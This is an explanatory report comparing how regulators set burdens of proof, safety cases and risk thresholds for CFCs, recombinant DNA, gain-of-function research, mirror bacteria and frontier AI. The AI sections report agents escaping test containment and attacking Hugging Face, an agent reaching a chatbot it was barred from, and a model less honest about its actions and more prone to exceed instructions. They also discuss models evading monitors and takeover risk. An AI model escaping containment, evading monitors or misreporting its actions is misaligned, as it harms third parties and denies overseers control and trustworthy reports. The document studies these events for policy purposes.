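A simpler case shows how much a flexible policy can gain. Suppose a system is equally likely to have an initial risk of 5 percent or 80 percent, the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and annual mortality is 2.5 percent. The best fixed launch date is about seven and a half years away, which gives a person alive today a 66 percent chance of seeing a successful launch. If a perfect test could show which risk the system carried, the developer would launch at once if the initial risk was 5 percent and after about 14 years if it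 was 80 percent, raising that person's chance to 76 percent.

Real tests are far from perfect. The tests in Bostrom's model can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and the measured gains from testing are small. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. He adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has already announced a release date may be unwilling or unable to do so.

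The model also treats the tests as independent, so a second pass is almost as informative as the first. If all the tests share a blind spot, a dangerous system that passes one will probably pass the rest, and repeated passes will make it look safer than it is.

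## What evidence has been enough to stop or restrict a technology?

A test result matters only if someone has to act on it. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision usually depends on who has to supply more of it, which is called the *burden of proof*. Critics may have to show that a technology is dangerous before it is stopped, or developers may have to show that it is safe before it can proceed.

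### Who has to prove what

American law places the burden of proof on the manufacturer in some cases and on the government in others. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals already on the market, a 1976 law required the government to show an unreasonable risk before restricting them. The Environmental Protection Agency used that law in 1989 to ban most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

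Suppose regulators have studied 100 technologies and still see a 10 percent chance of harm in each, which proves neither danger nor safety. If critics carry the burden of proof, all 100 go ahead and about 10 of them cause a loss L. If developers carry it, all 100 stop and society forgoes about 90 gains of size G. By the stopping rule, putting the burden on developers is better if L is more than nine times G.

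How strong the evidence must be, called the *standard of proof*, matters as much as who supplies it. If a technology starts with a 10 percent chance of being harmful (odds of 1 to 9), a critic who has to raise that to 95 percent needs evidence that is 171 times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is safe. A developer who has to lower it to 1 percent needs evidence that is 11 times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is harmful. A trial that every safe technology and one in ten harmful ones would pass is not quite enough, because passing it still leaves a 1.1 percent chance of harm.

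The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A firm that can sell a product until someone proves harm has little reason to look for harm, even though it often holds the best data. If the firm has to prove safety instead, it will pay for studies, but it will also be tempted to design them so that the product passes.

### How a safety case works

No developer can prove that nothing will go wrong, so the usual requirement is a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill people. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case and wait for a regulator to accept it.

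The developer starts with one claim about a stated setting, then splits it into claims small enough for evidence to support. For an AI company, the main claim might be that a training run will not harm anyone outside the laboratory. Supporting claims could be that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that it cannot get out of its test environment, and that monitors would notice if it did. The evidence might come from behavioural tests, attempted break-outs and drills. Reviewers then look for evidence that does not support its claim, and for dangers that no claim covers.

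Suppose the chance of a harmful attempt is 5 percent, containment fails in one attempt out of 50, and monitors miss one escape in ten. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at avoiding monitors. If the monitors miss half of all escapes, the chance is five times as high. A good safety case has to justify the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

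A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe.

In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Later that month, OpenAI set out how a developer could make a safety case for training a new model and began trying to follow the method itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that this would be enough but thought that full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice. The earlier timing matters because a safety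 case written just before release can't prevent harm that a model could do during training.

By December, OpenAI's leaders wanted to extend the burden to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. For the first level, they suggested criteria focused on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open who would enforce the proposal.

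### Counting false alarms

The case for making developers prove safety is weaker if most warnings turn out to be wrong. The best-known attempt to learn from past warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on hazards to health and the environment. The first volume, from 2001, drew twelve lessons from 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency's chapter *More or less precaution?* criticizes, among others, scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

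All the case studies in the first volume were false negatives, meaning that early warnings existed and nobody acted. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable. The cases therefore show that ignoring a warning can do great harm, but not how often warnings are right, because a warning that came to nothing could not have qualified as a false negative.

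For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find the missing cases, and compiled 88 alleged false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, then individual studies.

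| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution would have created another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that people who complain about overregulation are often wrong, since about a third of the examples those people cite were real risks. But the 32 open cases leave the rate of false alarms very uncertain. Excluding the 24 cases that concern inaction, partial risks or trade-offs, false alarms make up 6 percent of the remaining 64 if every open case turns out to be a real risk, and 56 percent if none does.

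The definition also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had by then listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A harmless product could easily stay in the uncertain group for decades.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Most came from four works by Mazur, Wildavsky, Lieberman and Kwon, and Milloy that list supposed scares. Such lists overrepresent famous controversies and leave out technologies that developers quietly abandoned. Calculating a real error rate would require a list of all precautionary restrictions, drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

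Only two of the four confirmed false alarms were restrictions on a product. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after it caused bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. They also held back food irradiation after animal studies in the 1960s suggested harm. In a third case, the government had farmers plant extra corn to make up for expected losses from a blight, which did much less damage than predicted.

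The fourth was a mass vaccination programme, which began after a new swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base in 1976 and one died. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion, so if the vaccine could have prevented losses on that scale, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was at least 2 to 3.5 percent. No pandemic came, and after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, the authorities suspended the programme because of reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.

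Acting was defensible given what scientists knew, but one adviser had suggested a better option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can correct false alarms quickly. Regulators corrected the swine flu false alarm in less than a year, but the warning labels on saccharin stayed until 2000.

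### Chlorofluorocarbons

The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) names the damage to the ozone layer among the first volume's cases. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had seemed unusually safe, because they neither burn nor poison people, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that their stability was the danger. CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

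Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions that destroy ozone leave the chlorine atom free again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Scientists knew the chemistry from laboratory work and had found CFCs throughout the atmosphere. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences judged the mechanism sound and estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7 percent, with a range from 2 to 20 percent. The criterion was in effect that there was a plausible mechanism for serious harm and little would be lost by stopping. Pumps and other propellants could replace CFCs in deodorant, while refrigeration, which had no ready substitute,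 was exempt.

The academy's later estimates of the eventual ozone loss were about 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Anyone following these estimates would have felt reassured until 1985, when British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent. The models had not predicted this drop because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, which in this case led to the danger being underestimated.

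In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the negotiators relied on the general theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Measurements from research aircraft soon confirmed that chlorine was responsible for the hole. Governments then tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and later moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

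Later evidence has strongly supported the restriction. According to the 2022 scientific assessment for the protocol, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and about 2040 over most of the world. A 1994 book had dismissed ozone depletion, so it is one of the 88 alleged false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk.

The case is a good precedent for acting on a mechanism for harm before anyone observes damage, but a weaker one for giving up a technology altogether, since refrigerators kept working with other chemicals.

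### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The usual host, *E. coli*, is a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. Some scientists feared that a laboratory strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that their concern was about potential risks, not demonstrated ones. Researchers appear to have complied almost everywhere.

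The scientists also made the decision to resume. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to continue under stringent guidelines, which influenced the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Experiments judged riskier required more secure laboratories and host bacteria less able to survive outside them. The 1976 NIH rules banned a few kinds of experiment outright.

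Tests then reduced the fear. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* proved too weak to establish itself in the human gut. To test the original worry directly, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

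No epidemic has followed, even though laboratories and drug companies now use the technique on an enormous scale. The record since the rules loosened is much better evidence that the feared risk was very small for ordinary experiments than a clean record under strict containment would have been, because the containment might have prevented an epidemic.

In hindsight, this was close to a false alarm, but it caused little disruption. The full moratorium lasted about seven months. The stricter rules lasted longer and hindered some research. In 1978, for example, a Harvard team had to take its work on insulin genes to a high-security laboratory in England. The pause worked partly because the feared harm was easy to test on a small scale, and because the people who had to stop were few and largely shared the concern.

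### Gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments are those that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. About 60 percent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though the true fatality rate was probably lower because doctors miss mild cases.

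In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on research that could make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals, which they later extended to a year. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and let governments review their rules. They lifted the moratorium in January 2013 because several countries had decided on conditions for the work, not because anyone had shown that the risk was small.

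In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause followed accidents at the government's own laboratories, including a possible exposure of staff to anthrax. Although none of the accidents involved an enhanced virus, they were evidence of how reliably good laboratories follow procedures, one of the main inputs to any estimate of the risk.

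Those estimates were far apart. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each year that one laboratory did such work. At 20 million to 1.4 billion or more deaths per pandemic, that meant 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that, by his calculation, an accident of the relevant kind would happen in his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Under Ord and colleagues' method, if there was even a 1 percent chance that he was wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure was correct, the risk would be about one in a million a year.

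The NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and a draft of its report came out in December 2015. Gryphon found that only a few kinds of experiment could pose a much higher pandemic risk than work with natural strains, mainly by making a virus more transmissible or better at evading immunity. It mostly estimated relative risks, because the data on accidents and human error were too poor to estimate absolute risks reliably, and it described the benefits largely in words.

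Critics objected that an assessment of relative risk could not determine whether the experiments were acceptable. If an enhanced strain is ten times as risky as a natural one, the experiment might be acceptable if work with the natural strain causes one pandemic in a billion laboratory-years, but indefensible if it causes one in 10,000. Comparing relative risks with unquantified benefits also cannot show the point at which benefits equal risks. The criticism is fair, but missing data made absolute risks hard to estimate, and Gryphon did narrow the dispute to a small set of experiments. In December 2017, the government replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review, which required that a project's expected benefits justify its risks and that there be no safer way to obtain those benefits.

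A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order that gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay.

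The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 28 July as the release date. The policy bars federal agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one. Research that only might have such an outcome can go ahead after an independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban, so scientists have to show that their work is not of the banned kind.

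The policy has no numerical limit. A possible outcome counts if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and serious harm can be as limited as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, which is far below a global catastrophe. The role of benefits is also unclear, because the opening section rules out some research "in any circumstance" but a footnote says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm.

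The ban covers only federal money, so stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist. The policy set deadlines of October 2026 for the main review body and mid-January 2027 for the last of the agency guidance.

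Later evidence has not shown who was right about the risk. The origin of covid-19 is still in dispute, and no known pandemic has come from an enhanced flu virus. Few laboratories do such work, so that record is consistent with both Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates and much lower ones. Governments have changed the restriction several times, mainly because they changed their minds about who should bear the burden of proof.

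### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. As recently as 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at a workshop for the US National Science Foundation picked mirror bacteria as a compelling idea to fund, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

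In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded such organisms as a long-term goal. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the group's conclusion that it "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

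The group's criterion was that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would not be dangerous. This standard is hard to meet because the most direct evidence would come from making the bacteria. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to isolated mirror molecules, but a living, multiplying bacterium might behave differently, and the first escape could be irreversible.

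The stopping rule is easier to defend here because a ban would give up little. Mirror molecules could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. If releasing the organism would do a million times as much harm as having it would do good, the rule favours a ban whenever the probability of disaster is above one in a million. The proposed mechanism is specific enough to take such a probability seriously.

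Efforts to stop mirror life have so far required few people to give anything up. The Congressional Research Service says that mirror life is not feasible at present and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria say they do not believe anyone is now trying to make them. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund such work.

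Governments have begun to restrict the creation of mirror organisms. The American policy of July 2026 counts it as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Advisers disagree mainly about timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare for regulation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting slow measures, such as laws and treaties, at the same time.

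The dissent is partly about the size of the danger. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that a scientific board advising the UN secretary-general warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic spread, while British government advisers stressed the uncertainty. A reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. The bacterium would also find less food it could digest, although engineers might be able to correct that.

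Scientists disagree more sharply about how early to stop. In September 2025 Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image enzymes, published a commentary in *Nature* asking whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post from that month, describes upcoming meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies on where to draw the line. Mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the part of a cell that makes proteins, are a hard case because they could produce useful drugs cheaply but would also be a major step towards a complete mirror cell. Banning only the complete cell would give up few benefits. A ban that included ribosomes would give up more, but it would stop people further from the danger. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion at one of these meetings, and another conference followed in Singapore in September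 2026.

### Pauses after incidents at AI companies

Restrictions on mirror bacteria came before any incident, while OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its own systems had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model designed to work on long tasks, then suspended access when the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not detected. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests from the failures, retraining the model, beginning to monitor whole sequences of actions and giving users more control.

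In a more serious incident the same month, AI agents under test escaped their restricted environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its set of safety rules, requires safeguards during development for any model at that level, even one the company doesn't plan to release.

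OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that engineers had to isolate untrusted code more strongly, restrict network access and test the defences continuously before paused work could resume, and that the company assessed workloads one by one. For its largest planned run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence from smaller training runs that the model would behave as intended. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

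One of the new rules reverses the burden of proof. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by about 20 percent.

A single incident can justify such a large change because it is strong evidence that the safeguards are poor. Suppose a company is 95 percent confident that its containment is good, and the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 with good containment and 1 in 10 with poor containment. One escape raises the probability that the containment is poor from 5 to 84 percent. It would take a very large number of theoretical arguments to change the estimate as much. But learning from incidents works only if the first one is small enough to survive.

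In September an agent in training reached a public chatbot it was not supposed to access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Soon afterwards OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Using the previous model as the standard is easier than applying an absolute one, but it would allow a dangerous model to replace an equally dangerous one.

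Anthropic, a competitor, delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, so the delay is not another response to an accident.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its own staff and a committee of its foundation's board oversee those decisions. OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough, whereas an oil company in the North Sea has to convince a government regulator.

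## Which risk thresholds are in use, and do they work?

Before a regulator can accept or reject a safety case, someone has to decide how safe is enough. For decades, regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft have set numerical *risk thresholds*, which limit the probability or size of harm. AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which limit what a system can do.

### Limits in established industries

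Regulators limit two kinds of risk. *Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person will die in a given year because of an activity. *Societal risk* is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. A chemical plant might expose each of its neighbours to a 1-in-100,000 annual risk of death. The worst accident would kill ten neighbours if only ten people live nearby, but could kill thousands if 50,000 do, even though the individual risk is the same.

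Regulators limit societal risk using a graph with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people on the vertical axis. Analysts plot a plant's curve on this graph, and it has to stay below a line the regulator draws.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote down its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988. According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, it wanted to get away from the idea that things are either safe or not safe. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to all industries. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, divides risks into three regions:

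- **Intolerable.** The operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. The region starts at a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of death for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.
- **Broadly acceptable.** Below about one in a million a year, following up-to-date good practice is normally enough.
- **Tolerable if ALARP.** Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP).

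Under the ALARP rule, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that the operator subtracts its own savings, such as lower repair bills, from the measure's cost. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident that would kill 20 people, and a new valve would halve that chance for 30 years. The valve prevents 20 × 0.00005 × 30 = 0.03 deaths on average. At £2 million a life, the benefit is £60,000. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator has to buy the valve at any net cost up to £180,000.

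Nuclear and aviation regulators have their own figures:

| Regulator and event | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| HSE: a single accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation: an accident at a site kills 100 or more people | Limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, target of 1 in 10 million |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor |
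| US and European aviation regulators: a failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each type of failure |

Regulators derived the aviation figure from past accidents. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance among them.

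We can check limits like these against accident records. Five power reactors have had severe meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year, more than twice the American benchmark, although the reactors were old designs and only one was American. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average annual risk of a fatal accident at work in Britain below 1 in 100,000, less than a hundredth of the intolerable level. Office workers lower the average, which explains part of the gap, but the figure still suggests that the duty to keep reducing risk matters more than the upper limit.

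### Why the limits do not extend to extinction

One could extend the societal limits to 8 billion deaths, as Kent did with the rules on nuclear waste. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths becomes about 1 in 800 billion a year for extinction. Dutch planners long used a stricter guide for chemical sites, in which ten times as many deaths required a frequency a hundred times lower. That guide would give about 1 in 60 billion trillion a year for extinction. The gap between the two rules grows from a factor of 1,000 at 100 deaths to a factor of 80 billion at 8 billion deaths, and nobody designed either rule for events so far outside experience.

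Individual risk limits, by contrast, allow too much. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of human extinction gives each person a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from it each year, the most HSE tolerates for the public. Yet it also means 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1 percent chance of extinction within a century.

Industrial limits also depend on people surviving to correct them. After a meltdown, regulators can compare the accident record with their estimates and tighten the rules. And no one could show that a new technology meets a limit of 1 in 800 billion, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger.

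The ALARP principle extends more easily, because it compares costs with reductions in risk and doesn't need a curve. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If each life is valued at $7 million, developers would have to adopt any measure that achieved this reduction for less than $56 billion, before adding a factor for gross disproportion. But they would still need to estimate the reduction. Without an upper limit, the rule could also allow a very large risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

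### Capability thresholds and the EU code

A capability threshold is easier to apply than a risk threshold because developers can test what a model does. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often safeguards will fail and how much damage will follow. OpenAI's capability threshold for self-improvement, for example, is met when AI makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place.

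Those omissions make capability an imperfect stand-in for risk. If the number of people trying to misuse a model doubles, so does the risk, but the model's test scores stay the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that ten of the twelve developers assessed had almost nothing in their frameworks on monitoring such outside changes.

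European rules encourage capability thresholds too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, which publishes a guide to the code, signatories commit to three steps for risks that could affect society as a whole:

1. They specify criteria for which risks are acceptable.
2. They determine whether the model's risks meet those criteria.
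3. They use the result to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable levels based on what models can do. Developers have to define these levels in advance, which makes it harder to change a limit just before a release. They should release a model only when all these risks are acceptable, but each developer chooses how much risk to accept, so the code does not ensure that the limits are strict enough.

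### What developers have promised

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent.

No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. The AI company xAI came close by setting a threshold for the size of the harm, at more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from certain attacks. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most therefore described how they decide much better than the level of risk at which they would reject a model.

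The scores were also low on whether a company would halt development if its safeguards were inadequate:

| Developer | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 percent | Commits to halting development at its highest capability level, but not to withdrawing a released model |
| Anthropic | 50 percent | Commits to pausing the training of more capable models, but uses weaker language about models in use |
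| Meta | 50 percent | Would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible |
| xAI | 50 percent | Says only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily |
| The other eight | 25 percent or less | No clear, binding commitment |

The evaluation covers companies' written rules rather than their actions. Its scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 rules, which it replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking contributed to its training pause in 2026, so a capability threshold can affect a real decision.

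California's law may unintentionally encourage vague promises. The state can fine a large developer up to a million dollars for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to stop at a precise threshold runs a much greater risk of a fine than one that promises only to "consider" stopping.

### A monthly cap on existential risk

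Regulators could instead limit the risk itself. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur, for example 1 percent a month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the cap. The assessors would have to predict failures rather than count them afterwards, because the first one could be irreversible.

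Unlike a limit on speed, a cap on risk rewards a company for making its technology safer. The company could stay within the cap by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that had behaved badly. It could also move faster when it had good evidence of safety.

The 1 percent is based on what the project thinks is achievable, not on what people would accept. In its example, going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project estimates that with good regulation and three leading companies, the United States could lower this chance to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. A 40 percent chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent per company per month when divided among three companies over 18 months.

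But slower development takes longer, and the monthly allowances keep adding up. If one company uses the full 1 percent for 30 months, the total is

1 − 0.99^30 = 26 percent.

The table shows how the total depends on the cap and the number of companies, assuming that their risks are independent.

| Cap per company per month | One company, 30 months | Three companies, 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 26 percent | 60 percent |
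| 0.1 percent | 3 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.9 percent |

A cap derived from a 40 percent risk could therefore permit a 60 percent risk. The project expects less danger in the early months, when actual risk might stay well below the cap. But because it expects more danger later, it would set the maximum for any single month above the 1 percent average.

The project admits that its threshold is "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit. The threshold, about 11 percent a year, is also more than 1,000 times the level HSE considers intolerable for the public. The project argues that even 1 percent may be extremely hard to achieve when AI is changing so quickly. This suggests that the threshold would be an improvement, but it doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable. If nobody could bring a risk below the intolerable level, HSE would treat that as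 a reason not to allow the activity.

### Can a cap and a deadline both hold?

A strict cap on monthly risk can require a long delay, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to enforce such a cap and to limit the delay to 12 months. That depends on how much safety research reduces the risk.

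His example uses a ceiling of about 1.6 percent per company, or 4.9 percent a month for three companies together. Without safety research, the final system would have a hazard rate 57 times the ceiling. The necessary condition follows in three steps:

1. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
2. If all computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17.2 months in total.
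3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

Safety research therefore has to be at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, or no policy can meet both promises.

Meeting this condition isn't enough, because a company also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan studies a policy in which the company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent if the company develops at full speed. At the assumed value, it is 2 percent.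 Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither a policy that works nor a proof that none exists.

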